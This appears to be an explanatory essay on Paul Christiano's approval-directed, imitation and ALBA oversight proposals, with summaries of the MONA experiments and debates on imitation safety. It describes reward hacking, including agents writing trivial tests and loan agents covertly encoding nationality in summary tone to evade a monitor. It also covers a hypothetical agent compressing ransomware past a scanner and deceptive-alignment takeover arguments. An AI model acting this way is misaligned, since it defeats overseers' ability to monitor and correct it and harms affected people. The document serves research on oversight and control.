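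In 2014, Christiano listed three big concerns about approval-directed agents: whether they could be as useful as goal-directed ones, whether people could define them using examples, and whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent one without introducing goals internally. He was "cautiously optimistic" about the first two. He called the third probably the most important, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

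### MONA: training one step at a time

IssaRice records another of Christiano's replies, which has since been tested experimentally. An approval-directed agent searches over single actions, not sequences of actions. If deceiving the overseer would take ten steps, the agent will do it only if each step gets a high rating by itself.

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method. They cite Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target, which they made precise enough for experiments.

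The MONA paper distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. A chatbot that flatters its user is hacking its reward in a single step. Multi-step reward hacking gets a high total reward only through a combination of at least two steps. It can be much harder to catch, because each step may look innocent and early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. MONA targets only multi-step reward hacking.

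Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, in situation s_i, the action

a_i = argmax_a ( r(s_i, a) + E[γ·r_(i+1) + γ²·r_(i+2) + …] ),

where r is the reward for the current step, the later terms are the rewards for future steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The future terms are where the agent's foresight comes from. They are also why it learns to set up a trick now that pays off later.

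MONA removes the future terms and replaces them with a judgment:

a_i = argmax_a ( r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a) ).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 1 point for writing valid tests and up to 1 point for passing them. If the tests are very easy, it earns 2 points, 1 for validity and 1 for the program. If they are thorough, it still earns 1 for validity, but the program passes only 60 percent of them, so the total is 1.6. Ordinary training therefore pushes the agent toward easy tests. Under MONA, the agent earns 1 point for either kind when it writes them, so training favors neither. This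 holds even if the overseer doesn't notice that the tests are too easy, because the agent gets no extra reward for writing them.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about agents' incentives, using diagrams that show which variables affect which. An agent has a "control incentive" over a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. At step i, an ordinary agent has control incentives over every state and reward from that step to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has them only over the current state, reward and approval. It therefore still has an incentive to manipulate whoever is giving approval at that moment, so the persuasion problem remains.

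The theorem is about which behavior training rewards, but a trained system might behave differently. The MONA paper notes that a model could have picked up a "character" from other parts of its training and might carry out multi-step hacks that MONA never encouraged.

### Three test environments

The team built three environments in which ordinary training would visibly go wrong. In each one, they gave both methods the same rewards and varied only whether rewards from later steps influenced the training of earlier ones.

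In the test-driven development task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Gemini was already good at coding, so the team told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary reinforcement learning produced agents that wrote correct but trivial tests and passed them easily. Their measured reward was high, but their programs did badly on good tests that the team had held back. The MONA agents had lower measured rewards but did better on the held-back tests. Both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests during training, but only the ordinary agents learned to rely on them.

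In the loan application experiment, the same model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team made up the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality always did. Over five runs per method, the ordinary agents scored higher than is possible without using nationality, but almost never set off the monitor. The MONA agents got roughly the best score possible without it. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, while the MONA agents' stayed about the same.

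The ordinary agents covertly conveyed an applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. Her summary included praise for her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the team changed only her nationality, to English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income.

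This bears on Christiano's plan to supervise internal steps, since the summary is an intermediate step and a monitor was rating it. Nationality still influenced the decision despite the rating, and stopped doing so when the team no longer rewarded the summary for the decision that followed. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent earned points for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. The team thinks the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

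**Camera Dropbox** is a simplified version of Armstrong's block-pushing example, with two boxes and the same loophole of blocking the camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. Here the team could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, it pushed in a single box as intended. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera.

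They also added random noise to the overseer's judgment. With more noise, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. But even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which it did the task well without cheating.

These experiments support one part of Christiano's case, that judging each step as it comes can remove the reward for a long deceptive plan, even if the overseer would never have recognised the plan. But the experiments were fairly small, with only two steps in the language model episodes, and the team designed all three environments so that hacking would appear.

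They also do not answer Carey's objection, because a MONA agent still looks for the highest-scoring single step. In the programming environment, for example, an agent could write code that checks for each expected test case and returns a memorised answer. This needs no earlier preparation, so MONA does not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks like this are often easier to detect and prevent. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it holds only if the developers make the steps small enough to evaluate accurately.

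### The overseer must not look ahead

The safety of MONA depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried what seems like a sensible improvement. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, which no longer learned, and used the quality of its decision as the approval, instead of asking a model whether the summary looked good. The cheating came back, because the agent learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary and the frozen copy responded to it.

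"MONA" lists six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of actions that would help them do so. This is quite restrictive, since the overseer has to be able to carry out the whole plan. The paper's main experiments used a looser version, in which the overseer predicts how useful an action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. Handing the prediction to a market or a research team allows cleverer plans, but traders might notice that the agent had hidden a loan applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high reward and drive up the approval, without telling anyone how the agent was getting it. Further down the list, the overseer or the AI plays out the rest of the task in a simulator. In the last method, the overseer watches what actually happens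 and rewards that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

This complicates Christiano's suggestion in *Approval directed agents* that giving the imagined Hugh "the benefit of hindsight" is one way to make him a better judge. Hindsight would improve his judgment of honest actions, but it would also let Arthur earn approval through results that only look good to Hugh, as the loan agent did. An overseer who judges only by foresight is safer but has less information to judge with.

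### The cost in performance

MONA agents will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, because they don't try to maximise the total. More seriously, they won't learn good strategies that their overseers can't understand, a limit that Christiano's chess example shared. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance.

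The MONA paper does argue that MONA could exceed human performance, and by more than imitation could. Its experiments give little evidence about how much performance MONA would lose on a task where the reward is accurate. In the programming environment, the MONA agents did better at the real task, but only because the team had chosen a reward that was easy to exploit.

In 2025 the MONA team advised against using the method for the systems of the time, because developers could still mostly detect and patch reward hacking, but they expected this to change. In one example, an agent that is supposed to make money on a computer discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A basic scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers then use the scanner's verdicts for ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The team compares training against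 a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent has no reason to learn to compress the code, because doing so wouldn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

MONA also makes Christiano's vague word "narrow" more concrete. Developers have to choose how much an agent may do in one step and how many steps ahead it optimises. Larger steps and longer horizons generally make the agent more capable and give it more room to cheat. A single step should be too small to do unacceptable harm. The team thinks this could severely restrict strongly superhuman systems, but they don't know how severely.

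### When the approval is learned

In Camera Dropbox, the overseer's judgment came from a calculation based on the desired behaviour. Real overseers would have nothing so reliable, so an obvious next step is to replace the calculation with a model that has learned to judge. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) did this.

Heath, an independent researcher, first checked the original comparison, mostly by analysing result files that the DeepMind team had released. In those files, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent. The released data therefore match the published claim, but retraining the agents from scratch would be a stronger test.

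Heath then trained two simple classifiers on examples of play, one to estimate the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour and the other to estimate the probability that it belonged to cheating. The overseer's approval for a move was the first probability minus the second. With the best version of this overseer, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes.

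Heath acknowledges that the agent may have avoided cheating only because it had barely learned to do anything. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of Heath's results come from a single run per setting. With full-length training, the agent might learn to do the task properly, or it might find errors in the classifiers and start blocking the camera again.

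## Why not simply copy the user?

Carey worried about agents that search for the highest rating. An imitation learner only copies its user, so it has no incentive to produce a misleading report to get a high rating.

Christiano called an agent that copies its user a "copycat". Its main attraction, he wrote in *Against mimicry*, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't scheme to take over the world unless its user would in its place. He thought the idea was more sensible than it first appears, but still seriously flawed.

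He thought the obvious objections to copying the user were weak. A person is never in exactly the same situation as a machine, but the user can operate the machine by remote control, so that her outputs have the same form as the machine's. If the user knows something the agent can't see, the agent predicts what she would do from the information it has. If the task is too hard for a person, such as controlling a robot's joints by hand, she can get help from an AI that handles the basic motions, and a second AI can learn to copy the two of them together. Copying can also use ordinary AI techniques. If the user would make a plan, a planning algorithm may be the best way to predict it.

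### Stacking blocks

Christiano could not remove the problem that machines and people are good at different things. Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the other 5 percent of the time the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can't work that fast, so it can either stack the blocks in 10 seconds or fail in nearly the same way as the person.

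Everyone would want the robot to stack slowly, but the person never does that. If the robot fails with probability q and stacks slowly with probability 1 − q, it matches the person on a given trial with probability 0.05q, which is highest when the robot always fails.

A more standard measure of how far one pattern of behaviour is from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. From the robot R to the human H it is

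D(R‖H) = q · ln(q / 0.05) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q) / 0).

The person's probability of stacking slowly is zero, which makes the divergence infinite whenever the robot has any chance of stacking slowly. If the robot always fails, the second term disappears and the divergence is ln(1/0.05), about 3 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), so the best copy by this measure drops the blocks every time.

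The divergence can also run the other way:

D(H‖R) = 0.95 · ln(0.95 / 0) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / q).

Next-word prediction minimises this version, because it penalises a model for giving low probability to what people actually do. The robot's probability of stacking fast is zero under every policy available to it, so the first term is always infinite and the measure can't rank any policy above the others.

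For a slightly better robot, minimizing the divergence D(H‖R) leads to a definite policy, but a bad one. Suppose the robot manages a fast stack once in a hundred tries when it rushes. The divergence is then lowest, at about 4.2 nats, if the robot rushes every time and drops the blocks in 99 cases out of 100. Stacking slowly would still raise the divergence, because it puts probability on something the person never does.

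Christiano concluded that copying a user doesn't guarantee that the agent will do only what the user would do. People shouldn't want that guarantee, since it would rule out the slow stack. An imperfect copy's behavior depends on how it approximates behavior it can't match.

Next-word prediction also enforces the guarantee quite weakly. Suppose a copy is perfect except for a 1 percent chance, at each decision, of some disastrous action that no person would take. D(H‖R) rises by only −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats, while D(R‖H) becomes infinite. Over a hundred decisions, this nearly perfect predictor would have a 63 percent chance of causing a disaster.

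The most obvious response is to go back to maximising an objective. Developers could infer the person's goal and have the robot pursue it, or have a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Christiano thought this was sensible, and the only response anyone really understood at the time. But it makes the robot search for high scores again, so he also looked for a way to fix direct imitation.

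### Meeting halfway

Christiano's solution, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, was for the person to do the task in a way that the machine can copy. He thought approval suited weak machines, which are unlikely to fool the person rating them, and imitation suited machines strong enough to copy people well. But real systems would probably be strong in some ways and weak in others, so they might be able to manipulate a user they couldn't imitate.

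The proposal is a game for three players. Hugh, the human, always does the task but otherwise tries to pass as the machine. Arthur, the machine, knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass as Hugh. Eva, another AI system, looks at what each did and guesses which was which. Christiano adapted the game from generative adversarial networks, in which one network imitates real data and another tries to spot the imitations. In his version, Hugh, the source of the real data, cooperates with Arthur, the imitator.

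In the block example, Eva would soon learn that fast stacks are Hugh's. Hugh would then slow down to 10 seconds. Since he always completes the task, Eva can now identify Arthur by a collapsed pile, and Arthur can pass as Hugh only by stacking slowly too. The robot ends up doing what everyone wanted, although nobody rewarded it for a standing pile.

Playing the game for every decision would take too much work, so once Arthur is in use, the system plays it only occasionally, much as people review only a few proposals in Christiano's approval-directed training scheme. In each round, the system pauses before carrying out Arthur's proposed action, x, and Hugh studies the situation without seeing x. He can question Eva to learn how it will judge and use other AI assistants. He then produces his own action, x′, and Eva guesses which of the two came from Arthur. If Eva is right, it scores 1 and Arthur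 scores −1; otherwise the scores are reversed.

Christiano described what this game can teach as the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur, meaning whatever both can do in ways that Eva can't tell apart. This can be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but the intersection includes no way to move. More exactly, the training fails if Eva can learn to divide the ways of doing a task into two groups, one that Arthur can't use and one that Hugh can't.

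So the game can't teach Arthur to do anything that Hugh can't do even with his assistants' help. One reader thought this seemed to combine the drawbacks of both approaches more than their strengths. Christiano proposed to overcome the limit by bootstrapping, in which weaker agents help people train stronger ones, but he was less sure it would work here than with approval-directed agents.

The game also relies heavily on Eva, which must tell success from failure, and Hugh has to understand Eva's model well enough to work around it. Experiments with adversarial networks had already shown that the two machine players need to stay roughly equal in skill. The advantage is that only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world. A catastrophic action would also mark Arthur as the machine, because Hugh would hardly ever take one, but this protects people only from catastrophes that Eva can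 recognise.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the game with a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Their algorithm finds a rule that separates an expert's behaviour from every strategy the machine has tried. The machine then looks for a strategy that the rule classifies as the expert's, and the process repeats. Christiano imagined using this method to teach a machine a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. The rule might become "if it collects a star, it's a human". The machine would then chase stars and finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. In Christiano's version, the player notices the rule and stops collecting stars.

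He suspected that researchers already did something like this informally, by choosing tasks and demonstrations that their systems were able to copy.

### Would imitation stop working?

In February 2016, Christiano argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machines, although most researchers didn't think of it like that. He expected that it might stop working as systems improved, and that developers would then replace or supplement it, but he didn't expect it to become dangerous.

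The block example suggests why they might. A machine that can do a task only in its own way gains little from copying someone who does it differently. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives much the same reason for current practice. He writes that imitation is useful for getting a model to succeed some of the time, but that developers generally avoid it afterwards, because a model's strengths differ from a person's and it learns best from its own attempts. If so, the safety of imitation doesn't do much to make the finished system safe, because developers have also trained it in another way.

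Human ability might also limit what imitation can achieve. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to believe that a model trained purely to imitate would generalise beyond the abilities of the people it copies. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reject the idea that imitation keeps such systems at a human level. Developers train models on almost everything people have written, so a model can plan with a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. It can also search faster than a person, use and write software tools, and perhaps run many copies of itself. The two positions are compatible, because a system could have only skills that some person has and still be far more capable than any individual if it combined those skills, worked very quickly and ran many copies at once.

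Christiano also doubted that copying humans would limit an agent to human-level performance. He thought that if the demonstrators had AI help, the resulting performance could "radically exceed human capabilities", though he admitted it was an open question whether this could make full use of a machine's abilities.

More recently, Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that copying people's behaviour doesn't give a model their ability to understand a new subject much better after a few months. The model's weights no longer change once imitation training is over, so it would have to reproduce the effects of months of learning without learning in the same way. Byrnes imagines a language model that is trained on data containing no linear algebra and then given several textbooks on the subject. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't build on what they contain, whereas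 a person with the same books could, given weeks or months.

One commenter answered that a model can write notes to itself and build each explanation on the last. Byrnes replied that the model would understand the notes no better than the textbooks. Nobody had run the experiment at the time. The argument applies only to models that learn purely by imitation.

### How exact does the copy have to be?

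Yudkowsky thought the idea of copying people was the most interesting part of Christiano's work. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he explains its appeal with the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily test whether the program solves the puzzle. They would find it much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Reinforcement learning rewards any program that passes the test, even if it also does something else. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer would write what the programmer would have written, with nothing hidden in it.

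Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation is "a bigger ask than superior capability". A machine that copies something exactly needs all of that thing's abilities in addition to its own. It is easier to build a Go program that would beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one whose play a scholar couldn't distinguish from his. Similarly, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

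A machine that could imitate people exactly would have to be extremely powerful, probably smarter than any human. Developers would already need to have this dangerous machine, and be able to trust it to imitate people, before they could use it to build safe machines.

A rougher copy would need a less powerful machine, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would stay safe. He would expect the copy to be fairly safe if it behaved exactly like Christiano with 5 fewer IQ points and developers somehow knew that this was the only difference. But if they knew only that people couldn't tell the copy from a human, they would have no protection against flaws that people can't detect.

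Christiano agreed with most of this. He accepted that perfect imitation would solve the Rubik's Cube problem, but he didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped to use what he called informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer has enough insight into how the weaker agent chose its actions to notice harmful side effects. He also wanted ways to find the situations in which an agent was most likely to behave badly. He thought that with both, developers could train imitators that "mess up all over the place" without becoming dangerous.

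Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes the simplest reason for thinking Christiano's plan safe, though it doesn't refute the plan. An inexact copy's safety depends on oversight and reliability, both of which Christiano considered hard, unsolved problems. He said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

### Could an imitator cause human extinction?

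*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of imitation. Its main argument is that an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't take control of humanity and let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that did these things would be imitating people very badly.

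They then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour.

Yudkowsky made the earliest of the six arguments in 2008. Predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about, so a predictor may contain a part that makes those decisions to predict accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over the world, so that part might try to gain control. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part has only ever seen its choices affect a computation that ends when the prediction is made, so the simplest explanation of its experience is that its choices affect nothing else. It may need to know a lot about the outside world to predict people, but it has no reason to think it can act there.

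In 2023 Yudkowsky also argued that a machine that can simulate a person planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that people plan fairly lazily, without trying to use every resource in the universe, and that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. A simulated manager might work out which emails would get computers built, but the computers won't be built unless someone sends those emails. Developers do connect AI systems to email, but a pure imitator should still send what it predicts a person would send, which may not be what its planning part worked out.

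David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one and take over the world to ensure X. Cohen and Hutter argue that the training data rules this out, because people never plan so extremely and it would be odd to explain most of the data as human behaviour and a few cases as perfect planning.

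In an earlier online discussion, Krueger had suggested that a neural network might discover planning in general before it learns the limits and habits of human planning, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter's answer doesn't entirely deal with this problem, because it applies best to a learner that has finished training.

Gwern Branwen makes his argument in a 2022 short story, where a model that imitates text comes to treat its own output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues that story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone deliberately sets it up. Even then, the model would be imitating a human author, and human authors can't write plans for world domination that work in reality. Branwen considered the scenario only plausible enough to discuss.

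In 2016, Christiano himself gave the strangest argument, which is that intelligent beings in another universe could manipulate a very thorough predictor. Such a predictor considers many possible explanations of its data. In some of them, the beings have broadcast exactly this data, hoping that a predictor somewhere will take them seriously. After many accurate predictions, they slip in a few well-timed "mistakes" that serve their interests. Cohen and Hutter object that the beings would have to choose which world's data to broadcast. The predictor could assume that its data comes from a world chosen in the same way, which is a simpler explanation because it leaves out the beings. Christiano thought only that his argument might be correct for the systems that people will actually build.

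The last of the six is about deception. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a system with its own goals might behave well during training so that the training wouldn't change those goals, and then pursue them afterwards. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples were about reinforcement learning and not imitation. They make two further objections:

- The deceptive part would have to believe that it exists in a lasting world where its present choices affect its future self. Nothing about predicting human behaviour requires this belief.
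- During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. "A rock could do that." Training would therefore tend to wear it away or put its parameters to better use.

The second objection depends on how developers build the network, and Cohen and Hutter admit that it isn't conclusive. The first objection seems weaker for language models than for imitators in general. Much of a language model's training text describes computers, AI and AI training, so it contains the information needed for these beliefs, even if the model doesn't need to apply them to itself.

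Before the journal version of Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared, Grilo (2024) shared a preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a reader who agreed with its conclusion objected to its main argument. The reader argued that no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to, and that plenty might have tried if they could. Nobody knows how people would behave with that much power, the reader said, so we don't know how a faithful copy would behave either. The reader thought imitators were probably safe because they wouldn't become powerful enough, but considered this a poor guarantee in the long run.

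This objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction, because even a tyrant usually wants people to rule. But "existentially safe" is a low standard, since an AI that perfectly imitated a tyrant or a fraudster would meet it.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion applies only to pure imitation. They regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term as a serious extinction risk. Developers often combine the two methods by training a model with rewards while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier, purely predictive model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find, in theory, that this penalty can't be relied on to control the agent when the earlier model is an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. They argue that if the method fails even with this predictor, developers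 should be wary of it as real systems become more careful and open-minded reasoners.

The 2024 preprint of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests using a "pessimistic" imitator instead, which gives an action a high probability only if all of its leading theories about the person do. Staying close to this imitator could in theory stop the agent from attempting actions the person never attempts. But nobody yet knew how to build a practical version, so Cohen and colleagues had no experiments to show that it works.

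## How was ALBA supposed to turn a weak agent into a strong one?

An act-based agent is only as good as its overseer's judgment, whether it copies the overseer or seeks a high rating. Christiano proposed to get around this limit by improving the overseer along with the agent. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself. The smarter agent can then do the same for its successor, and so on, until technology, rather than the overseer, limits the agents' ability.

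### An overseer who consults the agent

Christiano first described this in December 2014, when he noticed that the approval rule almost allowed for it already. Arthur, the agent, takes the action that Hugh, the overseer, would rate highest if someone asked him, "How do you rate action a?" Hugh could consult Arthur before answering. Arthur's advice is also an action that Hugh could rate, again after consulting Arthur.

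If H(a; A) is the rating Hugh gives action a when he can consult an agent that follows policy A, then Arthur's policy has to satisfy

A = argmax_a E[H(a; A)].

A appears on both sides of the rule, so following it literally would require an endless chain of consultations before Arthur could act. In practice, Arthur would learn from examples. Each time Arthur proposed an action, the system would, with some probability, ask Hugh to evaluate it, and his answers would train a model of his judgment. At first Hugh would judge more or less alone, because an untrained Arthur would give useless advice. As Arthur improved, the two would judge better together, and Arthur would learn from their joint judgments.

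The training procedure in *Concrete approval-directed agents* lets an operator who is reviewing a proposal start as many extra agents as she needs to help her. The second learner can challenge every action these agents take, instead of one in a hundred. Christiano had also recommended a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent program that would filter whatever the learners told the operator. He dropped the idea because the learners might find ways to communicate with the filter. As far as he knew, nobody had studied bootstrapping.

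In both versions, the agent that proposes an action can also advise on whether it is good. If Arthur overrates bold business plans, it will propose bold plans and then tell Hugh they are sound. ALBA avoids this circularity by putting the agents in a fixed order and having an overseer built from each agent supervise the next.

### The algorithm

ALBA alternates between fast agents, A(1), A(2) and so on, and slow overseers, B(0), B(1) and so on.

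1. B(0) is a human.
2. To train A(n), the system shows it a state s, and A(n) picks an action a. The overseer B(n−1) looks at the state, the action and a record of the computation that led A(n) to choose it, then gives a reward r. A(n) learns to pick the action with the highest expected r.
3. The system builds B(n) by letting A(n) control a simple computing environment for many steps.
4. The developers raise the limit on the next agent's capacity slightly, from c(n) to c(n+1), and return to step 2.
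5. After N rounds, A(N) goes to work. The earlier agents only ever judge other agents and never act in the world.

Researchers now call step 2 distillation, because it trains a fast agent on the judgments of a slower, stronger system. Step 3 is amplification, which combines many calls to a fast agent into a slower, stronger system.

The scheme works only if the agents' abilities stay in the right order. A(2) should be more capable than A(1), or the round has achieved nothing. It should also be less capable than B(1), or it may learn to fool its overseer. In general,

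ability of A(n−1) < ability of A(n) < ability of B(n−1).

Amplification has to open a gap between A(n−1) and B(n−1), and the next agent has to fit inside it.

Christiano's January 2017 slides describe a looser version. An expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. The agent can learn by imitating the expert, by receiving the expert's feedback, or by inferring what the expert wants from the expert's behaviour. These methods correspond to the three act-based designs. The expert also stays involved in every round, whereas in ALBA the human judges only A(1), and each later overseer is an agent working alone.

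### Training one agent

ALBA makes every episode a single step, the restriction that MONA later tested. The agent sees a state, acts and may receive a reward, and then the episode ends. If A(2) could write a note today that would make B(1) give higher rewards next week, A(2) would get no credit for those rewards.

This works only if the learning algorithm treats episodes separately. Christiano called this assumption "apparently optimistic" in *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, but he thought it was reasonable because most existing algorithms already worked this way or needed only trivial changes, and in many settings developers could reset the learner between episodes.

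The same post defines what counts as a good learner. Compare the learner with a fixed policy X over the same sequence of T episodes. The regret is

regret = Σ_t r_t(X) − Σ_t r_t(learner),

which is the total reward the learner gives up by not having used X from the start. The learner is "competitive" with X if the regret is small for every possible sequence. If X is how a particular person behaves, a competitive learner is at human level, and the size of the regret shows how much training it needed to get there.

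B(n−1) is much slower than the agent it oversees and can't judge every action, so the system requests a reward in only a small fraction of cases, as Christiano's earlier training procedure did. Christiano called this semi-supervised reinforcement learning because the agent can still learn something about its surroundings from the unrewarded cases.

Developers can't further reduce the number of judgments they need by collecting them once and reusing them. *Efficient feedback* explains that an algorithm's answers change during training, so people have to keep supplying new feedback. Judgments about one algorithm's answers are also of limited use for training the next algorithm, and ALBA trains a new agent in every round. In 2016, nobody knew whether an agent could learn well from so few rewards.

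B(n−1) is given a record of the agent's computation because two agents can give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose both rate a summary 0.8, but one compared it with the original text and the other has learned that long summaries tend to be good. B(n−1) can't distinguish them by their answers alone. The record is supposed to help, but only if B(n−1) can understand it, which is the problem of informed oversight.

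The capacity limit c(n) might be the number of adjustable values in the agent's network or the amount of computation it can use per action. If the developers raised it a hundredfold in one round, A(2) might be far more capable than B(1) and find actions that B(1) badly overrates. Raising the limit slowly keeps the agent less capable than its overseer but takes more rounds. For example, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds at 10 percent per round, but 7 if the limit doubles each round.

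The right speed would be hard to choose. The developers can set a network's size, but its ability is what matters, and a slightly larger network could be much better at a particular task. They would also need to know how much better B(n−1) is than A(n−1), which may differ from task to task.

### Why not just run the agent for longer?

Christiano didn't trust the obvious way to make A(n) stronger, which is to let the same network run for an hour instead of a second while keeping its own internal memory. A(n) has learned only to make single choices that its overseer likes. The overseer has never judged how it behaves over an hour of internal computation, so its good behaviour over one step is little evidence of how it would behave over thousands.

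The developers could also train the long run by rewarding its final result. But somebody would have to judge that result, and B(n−1) may not be able to assess an hour of A(n)'s work. Such training would also shape the agent's internal memory in whatever way raised the final reward. *Concrete approval-directed agents* warns that if developers let gradient descent, the usual training method, optimise the memory, it will not keep a format that people can read. The loan agents in the MONA experiments hid information in a similar way, even in ordinary English.

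Christiano's alternative was to put the memory outside the agent and treat each use of it as an action. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, the learner can write something down or forget part of its history, and the operator rates these choices like any others. ALBA applies this approach to all of an overseer's thinking. B(n) reads an item, asks a question or stores a result. Each is a single step of the kind A(n) learned to perform, and B(n−1) can judge any one of them.

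Christiano called his format for this memory "annotated functional programming". A functional program makes new data from old data instead of overwriting it. The annotations describe each piece of data in ordinary language. Christiano wrote the scheme as a program, *alba*, with stand-ins for the AI it would need. According to the program's notes, the environment is a list of messages, each of which can contain pointers to other messages. For example, a message might describe a pair whose first element is Paris and whose second is France, with each element stored in its own message.

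An agent in this environment has only a few commands:

- *view* shows the message behind a pointer.
- *ask* starts a new agent, gives it a question and returns its answer.
- *reply* sends back an answer to whichever agent asked.

If #1 and #2 point to two numbers, an agent can ask a helper for "#1 plus #2" without looking at either number. The helper can view them if it needs to. Because stored messages never change, an overseer can judge a command from the messages the agent saw and what it did next, without replaying everything that came before.

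In October 2016, Christiano gave an example of how a series of small questions can lead to a better answer. Suppose a system can't answer whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person can ask it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble. In ALBA, A(n) has to take the person's role and choose the questions itself.

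Christiano also described a task that this method might not be able to do. A large team has to write a good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and none has ever encountered calculus. Perhaps none of them could learn general relativity in a day, in which case the team would have to write a correct book without any member understanding the subject. He thought this sounded hard. If some tasks need an idea too big for one step of A(n), then B(n) might never manage them, no matter how many steps it took.

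### Rating a summary

Suppose a company wants an agent that reads a hundred-page report and a one-page summary, then rates the summary's accuracy from 0 to 1. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

**A(1)** is a small agent that a person trains on small tasks. It learns to determine whether a paragraph supports a claim, pick the section in a table of contents most likely to discuss a claim, split a short text into separate claims, and choose the next command in the computing environment. A person can check each of these in a minute or so, but A(1) could not rate the summary in one step.

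**B(1)** is A(1) working in the environment for 50 calls. Suppose A(2), the agent in training, has just rated a summary 0.9, and B(1) has to decide how much reward that rating deserves. It could spend its calls like this:

- 1 call to split the summary into ten claims
- 40 calls to check them, with four for each claim: choose a section, choose a page, choose a paragraph, and compare the paragraph with the claim
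- 6 calls to examine the record of how A(2) arrived at 0.9
- 2 calls to combine the ten results into a rating
- 1 call to compare the two ratings and set the reward

Suppose B(1) finds that three of the ten claims contradict the report and rates the summary 0.7. If the reward is 1 minus the difference between the two ratings, A(2) earns 0.8. It would have earned 1 for answering 0.7.

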